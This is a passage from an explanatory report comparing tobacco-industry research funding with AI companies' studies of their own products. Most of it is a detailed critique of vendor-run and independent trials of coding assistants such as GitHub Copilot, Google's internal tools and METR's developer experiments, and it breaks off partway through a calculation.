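These replies address publication control but do not rule out industrial selection. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* also reports that some grantees failed to declare the money. The foundation ended its funding agreement with Philip Morris International in 2023 and later changed its name.

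Researchers who take tobacco money have a fair complaint when critics attack the funding and ignore the data. A 2003 *BMJ* study, partly funded by the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR), found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. One of its authors wrote in Genetic Literacy Project's *Much of what we've been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (2024) that opponents called the paper disinformation and cited it in the racketeering case against tobacco companies, but that most of their charges made no reference to its data. The American Cancer Society did address the data. It objected that smoke was so common when the study began in 1959 that the supposedly unexposed group had breathed plenty of it. If that is right, the study would have underestimated the harm regardless of who funded it.

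Several journals now reject all tobacco-funded research instead of judging each study individually. *PLOS Medicine* has done so since 2010 and *BMJ* since 2013, according to *Tobacco in Australia*. A ban means editors don't have to detect subtle bias, but it would also exclude sound studies.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies, including AI developers, can influence research in many of the same ways. Companies are often the first to learn of their products' harms. Asbestos firms saw lung disease among their own workers, and documents leaked from Meta describe internal research on harm to teenagers. A chatbot maker may be in an even better position to notice harm because it routinely collects records of use, but its scientists are typically bound by non-disclosure agreements.

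AI companies also fund outside academics, as tobacco companies did, though much of that work is purely technical. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a closer parallel in social media, where Google, Facebook and Twitter supported research on nudging users not to share misinformation. They argue that this research shifts attention from how a platform works to how people behave on it. They may be right, but nobody has produced a memo like Pepples's showing that the companies funded the research to shift attention.

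In one respect, AI is harder for outsiders to study than smoking was. Hirayama could study the wives of smokers without needing anything from a cigarette company. Anyone can put test questions to a chatbot, but only its maker can see what millions of people discuss with it.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on benefits. Discouraging smoking had little downside for regulators, but discouraging AI use could also do harm, because AI can help with medical diagnosis, programming and scientific research. An AI company therefore has an interest in demonstrating benefits, as a drug company does, and in playing down harms, as tobacco companies did. It can also fix more of the harms it finds. Cigarette makers could not remove the cancer risk and keep the product, while an AI developer can often correct a chatbot's bad medical advice without losing customers, and may gain some. The tobacco precedent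 is more worrying for harms caused by heavy use itself, because reducing them would reduce sales.

Cigarette companies spent decades denying that smoking caused disease, whereas AI developers publish warnings about their own products. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings are evidence against a similar campaign of blanket denial, but a company can be open about future catastrophes and still withhold its records of harm to current users.

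No archive of AI companies' internal documents compares with the tobacco files. Leaks are a poor substitute, because the leaker chooses what to take. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have probably suppressed much more research than has leaked, but this is an inference from the leaks. Bero notes that tobacco and asbestos may dominate the known examples partly because courts forced those industries to hand over their files. Without similar access, outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies behave better than tobacco companies did or have simply disclosed less.

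## Coding assistants tested by the companies that sell them

Coding assistants are AI tools that suggest or write code for programmers. Their makers have published several of their own studies of these tools and disclosed many of the studies' weaknesses, whereas much of what is known about tobacco industry research came out through lawsuits. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sell GitHub Copilot, took part in four of the best-known studies. Google ran another, on tools that only its own staff could use.

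All but the latest of these studies tested tools from 2022 to 2024, which mostly completed code as a programmer typed. Coding agents can now carry out whole tasks, so the older results are outdated as a measure of how much AI helps programmers. The studies still show how companies test their own products.

### The 2022 Copilot experiment

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known figure about Copilot, that programmers who used it finished a task in 55.8% less time. One of the four authors worked at Microsoft, two at GitHub and one at MIT. GitHub's software timed the participants and scored their work, so the vendor held the data.

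The researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general release. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, which read requests as text and returned files but handled no real network traffic. The researchers timed each programmer until the code first passed 12 automated tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150.

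Thirty-five people in each group finished. The headline figure comes from their average times:

1. The Copilot group took 71.17 minutes and the control group took 160.89.
2. The difference is 89.72 minutes.
3. As a share of the control group's time, that is 89.72 / 160.89 = 55.8%.

The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the data fit anything from a modest time saving to a very large one. GitHub usually describes the result as "55% faster", which understates it, because finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working at 2.3 times the speed.

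Random assignment made the original groups of 45 and 50 comparable, but it did not guarantee that the finishers were. Ten people in the Copilot group (22%) and 15 in the control group (30%) did not finish. If Copilot's slowest users gave up, the 71-minute average leaves out the people the tool helped least. But if Copilot enabled some weak programmers to finish, their slow times make it look less helpful than it was.

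If all 25 people who did not finish would have needed 300 minutes, a hypothetical figure, the averages would be 122 minutes with Copilot and 203 without, a saving of 40%. If only the ten in the Copilot group would have needed that long, and the other 15 would have matched their group's average, the saving would fall to 24%. Leaving out the people who did not finish could therefore explain a good part of the effect, but those people would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain all of it.

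Several design choices favoured Copilot. It handles JavaScript well, and simple web servers are common in the public code it was trained on. Participants did not have to understand a large existing program. Both groups had the same pay scale, but it gave Copilot users little reason to check suggestions for faults that the 12 tests would miss.

Other features of the study worked against Copilot. The control group could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Copilot group got only a one-minute training video, and five of its members started without the tool because they had not finished signing up. The four slowest finishers, all in the control group, each took over 300 minutes, but Peng and colleagues report that the result held when they were excluded.

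They also acknowledged that a standardized exercise differs from collaborating on a large project, that results might differ for other tasks and languages, and that they had not examined code quality. In their exit survey, both groups put Copilot's benefit at 35% on average, although the control group had only watched a video about it. This suggests that programmers' own estimates of how much a tool helps may be unreliable.

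The caveats became less prominent as the 55% figure spread. GitHub's *Research*, the 2022 blog post that announced the result, included the confidence interval and both completion rates. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a post about a trial at the consulting firm Accenture, repeated the figure as "up to 55% faster" with no interval. DevClass (2024), a news site for developers, then reported the 55% as a finding from Accenture, although the figure came from freelancers writing a toy web server.

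### Pull requests as a measure

Programmers at work do different tasks, so researchers cannot time them all on the same one. Many workplace studies count pull requests instead, including *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025).

A developer adding a feature saves her changes to the code in small steps called *commits*. From time to time she runs a *build*, which turns the code into a working program or fails if the code contains certain errors. When the feature is ready, she submits all the changes as a *pull request*. Colleagues review it and, if they approve, *merge* it into the company's main code.

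Software records every pull request automatically, so researchers do not have to rely on programmers' guesses about their own productivity. At least one colleague has usually approved a pull request before it is merged. But the count ignores size and value, so correcting a spelling mistake can count as much as adding a payment system. A developer who splits a change into three pull requests triples her count without doing more work. An AI tool could raise the count in this way, or lower it by encouraging larger changes. The count also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the code and fixing it later.

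Companies use pull requests differently too. Before the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, Microsoft developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week and Accenture developers 0.13. Accenture's developers change clients' live systems, so each pull request has to pass several reviews. Cui and colleagues therefore measured percentage changes within each company. Most developers submitted nothing in a typical week, while a few submitted hundreds, so even a large trial gives imprecise results.

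### Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer

Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, and the others were at Princeton, MIT and the Wharton School. An MIT programme funded two of them. The companies ran the experiments themselves to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, then shared the data. In each experiment, randomly selected developers or teams got access to Copilot before the rest.

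| Company | Trial period | Developers analysed | Increase in pull requests among Copilot users | 95% confidence interval | Weight in the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,521 | 27.4% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | Jul – Dec 2023 | 316 | 17.9% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,030 | 54.0% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
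| All three | | 4,867 | 26.1% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The table's intervals and weights are calculated from the standard error that the paper reports for each estimate. More precise estimates count for more in the pooled result, so almost two-thirds of it comes from Microsoft, which owns Copilot. The manufacturer had the most developers but contributes little, because some teams got Copilot only six weeks before others. The two trials outside Microsoft give a similar average of about 24%, but with an interval from −10% to 57%. The evidence from companies that do not own Copilot is therefore consistent with Microsoft's result but too weak to confirm it.

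Microsoft's trial ended earlier than planned, in April 2023. Stopping a trial early can exaggerate a benefit if the sponsor stops when the results look good, but Cui and colleagues say this one ended because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. The early end probably made the study's estimates less precise, since many developers in the treatment group had only recently started using Copilot.

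The researchers did not pre-register the trials. Peng (2024) registered them under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* on 7 October 2024, about nine months after the last one ended. The entry lists pull requests first among six main outcomes, but a late registration cannot show that anyone chose that measure beforehand. Cui and colleagues disclose the lack of pre-registration and explain that they only analysed experiments the companies had already run. Peng states in the entry that the data are not public, although *Management Science* offers data files with the published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

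Pre-registration would have been particularly useful for the decision by Cui and colleagues to give more weight to weeks when Copilot use differed most between the groups. This is a reasonable way to gain precision, because weeks in which both groups use the tool equally provide little information about its effect. But without the weighting, the pooled estimate is 18.7%, with an interval that includes zero (−11% to 48%). The appendix reports both versions, so readers can see how much the weighting matters, but they cannot tell whether the researchers would have used it regardless of the result.

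The table also omits an earlier trial that Accenture began in April 2023 and abandoned after layoffs that included 42% of the participants. Microsoft then stopped recording some of the usage data. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the pooled result from 26.1% to 21.3%.

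Trials like this one often went unpublished in the drug research that Turner and colleagues examined. Cui and colleagues describe this trial in the main text and analyse it in an appendix because it was the only one with a negative estimate. They had good reason to leave it out of the headline result, since the missing usage data make it less reliable than the others.

### Why the 26% applies only to Copilot users

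Giving someone access to Copilot does not mean they will use it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were eligible signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminder emails in February 2023, the share rose to 42.5%. The users were volunteers, so comparing them with non-users would have thrown away the benefit of randomization. Cui and colleagues instead started from the random offer and adjusted for how many people accepted it. For the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the calculation works like this:

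1. Developers with an offer of Copilot submitted 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. This average includes everyone who ignored the offer.
2. Over the whole period, average use of Copilot was about 18 percentage points higher in the group with the offer.
3. If the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it, the entire 3.9% must come from that 18%. The effect on each user is then 3.91 / 0.176 ≈ 22%.

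The 27.4% in the table comes from applying the same reasoning to a longer period, with the weighting described above. It estimates how much Copilot helped developers who started using it because of the offer. They might gain more than average if developers sign up when they expect to benefit, or less if the busiest developers ignore such emails.

A manager deciding whether to buy Copilot for everybody might care more about the effect of offering it. At Microsoft and Accenture combined, that effect was 4.7%, with an interval from −2% to 12%. Cui and colleagues argue that the 26% figure may be the better guide for managers because adoption has risen quickly since the trials. That is a fair argument, but readers could easily mistake "26% more completed tasks" for the gain a company got from its licences.

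### Quality at Accenture

GitHub's 2024 blog post described a trial at Accenture that appears to be the second of the two that Cui and colleagues analysed. The post reported 8.69% more pull requests and an 84% increase in successful builds, and concluded that Copilot "doesn't sacrifice quality for speed". But Cui and colleagues found that the share of builds that succeeded fell by a statistically significant 17% among Accenture's Copilot users.

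A developer's number of successful builds can rise while her success rate falls. Suppose she used to run ten builds a week and five succeeded. With Copilot, she runs 19 and eight succeed. Her successful builds rise by 60%, but her success rate falls from 50% to 42%. Cui and colleagues estimate that the number of builds at Accenture rose by 92%, and suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's code and then building it to look for errors. A rise in successful builds is therefore weak evidence of quality if the total number of builds rises even more.

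The 8.69% increase is also small in absolute terms. Accenture's developers started from 0.13 pull requests a week, so each gained about one extra pull request every 20 months. The blog post gave no margin of error. The academic paper, which has two Microsoft employees among its authors, is much more cautious than the company's marketing about what appears to be the same trial.

At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found no sign that code quality fell after developers started using Copilot. The share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10%, and measures such as the number of review comments did not change significantly. The researchers could not examine the code itself and call for a more extensive study of quality.

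### Google's internal trial

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested three AI features on 96 Google software engineers in the summer of 2024. One completed code, another adapted pasted code to the surrounding code, and the third wrote code from plain-English instructions. All the authors worked at Google, which held the data. The researchers were evaluating their own team's products, although by a strict definition this is not a vendor study because Google did not offer these tools to outside developers.

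The task was closer to real work than writing a toy web server. Each engineer received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that stored messages on Google's internal systems. Almost everyone finished (47 of 48 with AI and 46 of 48 without), so this trial largely avoids the 2022 experiment's problem of participants not finishing.

The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the control group took 114, a saving of 16%. The researchers' main statistical test found a significant difference (p = 0.038). It used the logarithm of time so that a few very slow people would not dominate the result. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers' best estimate was a saving of 21%, with an interval from a 40% saving to a 3% loss. That estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

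The adjustment matters because the AI group happened to include more people who spent at least five hours a day coding (44%, against 28% of the control group), and these people were generally faster. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore have come from this imbalance. The paper's summary says that AI "significantly shortened" the time and then gives 21% as the best estimate, which could lead readers to think that the 21% was significant. The summary adds that the interval is large, and the full results clearly distinguish the significant finding from the 21% estimate.

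The features were already available across Google, so some people in the control group had to switch off tools they normally used. This could have slowed them down and favoured the tools in the comparison. Google's engineers also designed the task to use the full range of the company's developer tools. However, a separate team recruited the participants, and everyone received the same training before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers also reported that several of their predictions had failed, including that frequent users of AI tools would gain more from them.

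Paradis and colleagues wrote that they could not fully eliminate the risk of judging their own team's tools. They said that outside developers could not take part because they had no access to the tools, and that intellectual property rules made it difficult to hand the work to an outside firm. These constraints are real, but Google could have addressed part of the concern without sharing the tools by letting outsiders analyse anonymous timing data. The study also did not examine code quality.

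### Microsoft's diary study

Developers in a smaller Microsoft trial in the summer of 2023 grew to like Copilot, but the trial found no change in their output. For *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave some engineers Copilot for three weeks and asked others to avoid AI coding tools. Participants completed surveys before and after the trial and wrote short daily diaries, while Microsoft's systems recorded their work. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and the fourth was at the Institute for Work Life in Boston.

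In the Copilot group, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on the survey's scale, and agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. Microsoft's telemetry, the automatic record of what engineers do on their computers, showed no statistically significant effect on any of six measures, including code changes, pull requests and time spent developing software. The estimated effect on pull requests was close to zero.

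The survey and the telemetry therefore point to different conclusions about whether Copilot made a difference, but they measure different things. A tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster. The trial may also have been too small and short to detect a productivity gain, as Butler and colleagues suggest. They note that many participants did little coding during the three weeks because of meetings, planning and holidays.

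The study's criteria for its final sample probably favoured Copilot in the surveys. Of the 228 people who entered, the study kept 106 who had completed the final survey and at least one diary and had followed their instructions. Only 35 were new Copilot users and 29 were controls. The other 42 already used Copilot. About a quarter of the people who received Copilot never used it, and about a quarter of the control group tried AI tools anyway. Excluding both groups removed people who may have had the least interest in Copilot and weakened the balance that random assignment had created.

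According to the paper's summary, 84% of participants also reported positive changes in how they worked. In the results section, however, the 84% is a share of the themes that researchers identified in written comments, and one comment could contain several themes. There were 99 comments but only 35 new Copilot users in the final sample, so many of the comments must have come from other people.

Microsoft's researchers reported that they found no measurable effect on output, which counts against the idea that the company suppresses every disappointing result. But the finding appears only in the body of the paper. The summary and conclusion describe the improved attitudes and leave out the telemetry results. Butler and colleagues say they were mainly interested in how developers felt, which is a legitimate reason for the emphasis. Still, a manager who read only the summary would not learn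 that a randomized trial of Copilot had found no detectable change in output.

### Command-line agents at Microsoft in 2026

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers much more capable tools. A command-line agent takes a written request, then edits files and runs programs with some independence. Microsoft's engineers had two of these agents in early 2026, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code, which Microsoft bought from Anthropic. All three authors worked at Microsoft, and the data came from its internal records.

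This was not a randomized trial. The researchers looked at engineers who were using either tool in the week of 5 January 2026, and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it:

1. They took a sample of engineers who had never used either tool and divided it into ten groups.
2. A statistical model learned how the users' output had moved with the output of those ten groups from October 2024 to early January 2026.
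3. From 5 January to 29 April, the model predicted the users' output from what the ten groups were doing.
4. The users actually merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

This method removes the effects of anything that changed everybody's output, such as a public holiday, but not the effects of changes limited to the people who took up the tools. An engineer who started a large project in January might have tried a new agent because of it, and would have submitted more code anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the method by pretending that the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found an estimated effect of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. This result makes a persistent error in the model less likely, but it cannot rule out that something else happened to users in January.

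Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. These differences could arise because people use coding tools more in weeks when they have more coding to do. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) examined this possibility for Copilot in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, an earlier study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers. According to the 2026 agent study, the Copilot study still found gains after accounting for effort. Murphy-Hill and colleagues still call their own week-by-week results an association, not proof that the agents caused the increase.

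Some of the researchers' choices probably made the tools look good. The study included only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout, so the 24% does not apply to people who rarely submit code. The supporting quotations came from people who had attended an internal event about coding agents and were probably more enthusiastic than average. But the researchers followed output for almost four months, long enough to notice if an initial benefit quickly faded, and found no clear decline. Their summary of earlier research includes the diary study, which found no measurable effect, and an independent trial by the nonprofit METR in which AI slowed developers down.

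The paper is unusually direct about its conflicts of interest. It states that Microsoft sells AI tools, encourages their use and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and that this may have shaped the study's questions, design and interpretation. It also discloses that GitHub Copilot, mostly running Anthropic's models, drafted the first version of the paper and wrote the analysis code. It acknowledges that people chose whether to use the tools, that counting merged pull requests favors small and frequent changes, and that the study could not show whether the extra code made better software. The summary is less careful, and says that users merged about 24% more pull requests "than they would have otherwise".

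The conflict of interest is strongest where the study compares Copilot CLI with Claude Code. Among engineers who used only one of them, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more. The intervals are narrow and do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two groups were not comparable, because Claude Code had gone mainly to particular divisions and individuals, while Copilot CLI was available more widely. Comparing each person's weeks with one another removes fixed differences in skill, but not differences in the kind of work people used each tool for.

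Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the result surprising, because programmers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working because Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes it. Either explanation would make the ranking a poor guide for other companies. Randomly assigning engineers to one of the tools would have given a fairer comparison, and Microsoft had licences for both. Shortly after the study period ended, Microsoft told its engineers that most of them would lose Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI.

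## METR's trials of coding assistants and why results differ

The best-known evidence that AI can slow programmers down comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR sells no coding tools, although it works closely with some AI developers on safety assessments. In 2025 it found that experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. Studies by Microsoft, GitHub and Google had mostly found that AI saved time or raised output. Funding might explain the difference, but so might METR's choice of different tasks, participants and measures.

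### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each task went through the same steps:

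1. The developer listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
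4. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen, and reported the hours spent, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

Developers in METR's trial defined their tasks before those tasks were randomly assigned, so splitting one job into three pull requests could not inflate AI's measured benefit. The workplace trials at Microsoft and Accenture were open to this problem because they measured output by counting pull requests.

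Allowing AI increased the average time per task by 19% across 246 tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast a 24% decrease, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% decrease and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers reported their own hours, which is a weakness. But they thought AI was helping, so wishful reporting would probably have hidden a slowdown instead of creating one. METR paid them $150 an hour with or without AI, which gave them no financial reason to hurry, whereas the freelancers in GitHub's 2022 experiment earned more for finishing sooner.

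Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence that six did not. The evidence on the other nine was mixed, unclear or absent. They could not fully rule out that the experiment itself had slowed people down. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, for example. The sample was also small, and the interval comes close to zero. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help in other settings, and that later models might speed up these same developers.

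METR had no obvious interest in finding a slowdown. It studies programmers partly to learn whether AI is accelerating AI development, and a large speedup would arguably make that work look more urgent. But any research group gets attention for a surprising result.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, largely to explain why readers should not rely on them.

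METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, for several reasons:

1. Some developers would not take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lacked the people who expected the most from it.
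2. Those who did take part held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.
3. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant to join or to submit such tasks.
4. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI. One of them finished none of these tasks.
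5. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time. While an agent worked on one task, they often did something else. If they counted the waiting time, AI would look slower than it was.

Withheld tasks could make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 4% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, and she keeps those three out of the trial. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but over all ten tasks AI would cut her time from 100 hours to about 82, a saving of about 18%.

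The real bias may be smaller, because METR says selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. Using METR's data, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's explanation. But the tasks they submitted can't be used to measure how much time AI would have saved on the ones they withheld.

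METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The slowdown therefore doesn't describe the effect of current tools well. METR also published an update that weakened its best-known result.

### What METR has measured since

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. A researcher might take minutes to build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, but the chart may add little to the project.

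METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers, perhaps too far. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers in general.

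METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, released in November 2026, avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This measures the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all.

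METR also examined whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR's 2025 trial had no such restriction, because METR collected the data itself.

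### Testing whether funding explains the gap

In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average benefit of AI was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g, interval 0.09 to 0.58).

The average was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was clearly above zero. Setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect of the tool, programming language, participants' experience, randomization or type of comparison. They did not test whether funding had an effect.

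Author affiliations give a rough substitute. Employees of the tool's maker co-wrote GitHub's 2022 experiment, the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, and Google's internal trial. The Bank for International Settlements published a study of CodeFuse, an assistant that the Chinese payments company Ant Group developed and tested on its own programmers. A Google researcher co-wrote a laboratory study of GILT, an experimental tool that used an OpenAI model. Of the nine remaining studies, university researchers wrote eight and METR wrote one.

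| Setting | Studies | Tool's maker took part | Other company author | No company author | Average benefit (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Company | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Open source | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.01 |

The tool's maker took part in every company study and in no open-source study, so the difference between 0.19 and 0.01 could reflect the sponsor, the setting or chance. But sponsorship does not explain the high laboratory average well, because five of the seven laboratory studies had no company author. University researchers also produced the two results that raised the overall average most.

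A simple comparison of company studies with independent ones would therefore be misleading. The 14 studies supplied 16 estimates, five of them from studies in which the tool's maker took part. If funding had no effect and every estimate matched the average for its setting, those five would average about 0.30 and the other 11 about 0.40. Companies would appear more cautious than independent researchers only because they ran fewer laboratory studies.

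Hedges' g also makes some workplace effects look small. Suppose developers submit an average of one pull request a week, with a standard deviation of two. A 26% increase is then 0.13 standard deviations. In a timed exercise that takes an average of 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 40, a 26% saving is 0.65 standard deviations, so the same percentage change gives a g five times as large. Part of the gap between the effects found in laboratories and in companies may therefore come from how much the measures vary.

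The effect of study quality is also hard to isolate. Maier and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.08 across the six estimates with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 across those with a higher risk, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). They rated all seven laboratory studies as higher risk, so poor methods and artificial tasks could each explain the pattern. They gave Google's trial and METR's 2025 trial the same rating, "some concerns", even though the two trials had opposite results.

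Small studies tended to report larger benefits. This can be a sign of selective publication, but it can also happen if small studies are mostly laboratory exercises, where AI does well. A statistical method estimated that no studies were missing. This is weaker evidence than the FDA's records provided for antidepressants, because nobody has a full list of the trials that AI companies have run.

Maier and colleagues also found that the average benefit stayed stable as they added newer studies, and suggested that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The evidence for this is limited, because a running average keeps all the old results and so changes slowly, and because the studies they pooled appeared no later than 2025.

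### An order to double output

Two studies from 2026 follow developers into the period when agents became common. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output, defined as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

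The company sells customer-support software and buys its coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, from others. It therefore had no direct stake in making those tools look good, although its managers had a stake in reaching their target. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing. The authors were from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, except for one independent researcher. The paper discloses that its lead author, Hao He, has since joined Microsoft.

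Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was higher among those who had used it more. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level increased output by 46%.

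The rest of the rise occurred for everyone at about the same time and might have come from AI, such as automatic code reviewers, or from something else. The 46% is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other statistical methods gave estimates of the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%, and the two lowest were not statistically significant.

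Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that developers did produce more code, but do not show how useful it was.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers covered 84% by the end. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, would not necessarily appear in that figure.

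### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happens after code is written. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

Developers who used all three kinds of tool, from code completion to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases (finished versions of their software). The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents because agents cannot release software themselves. Without agents, the increase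 in commits was 140%, still far larger than the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for limited human effort. The researchers found that σ = 0.25 fits their data, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose that θ is 0.5 and AI doubles the amount of code:

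1. A^ρ is 2⁻³, or 0.125.
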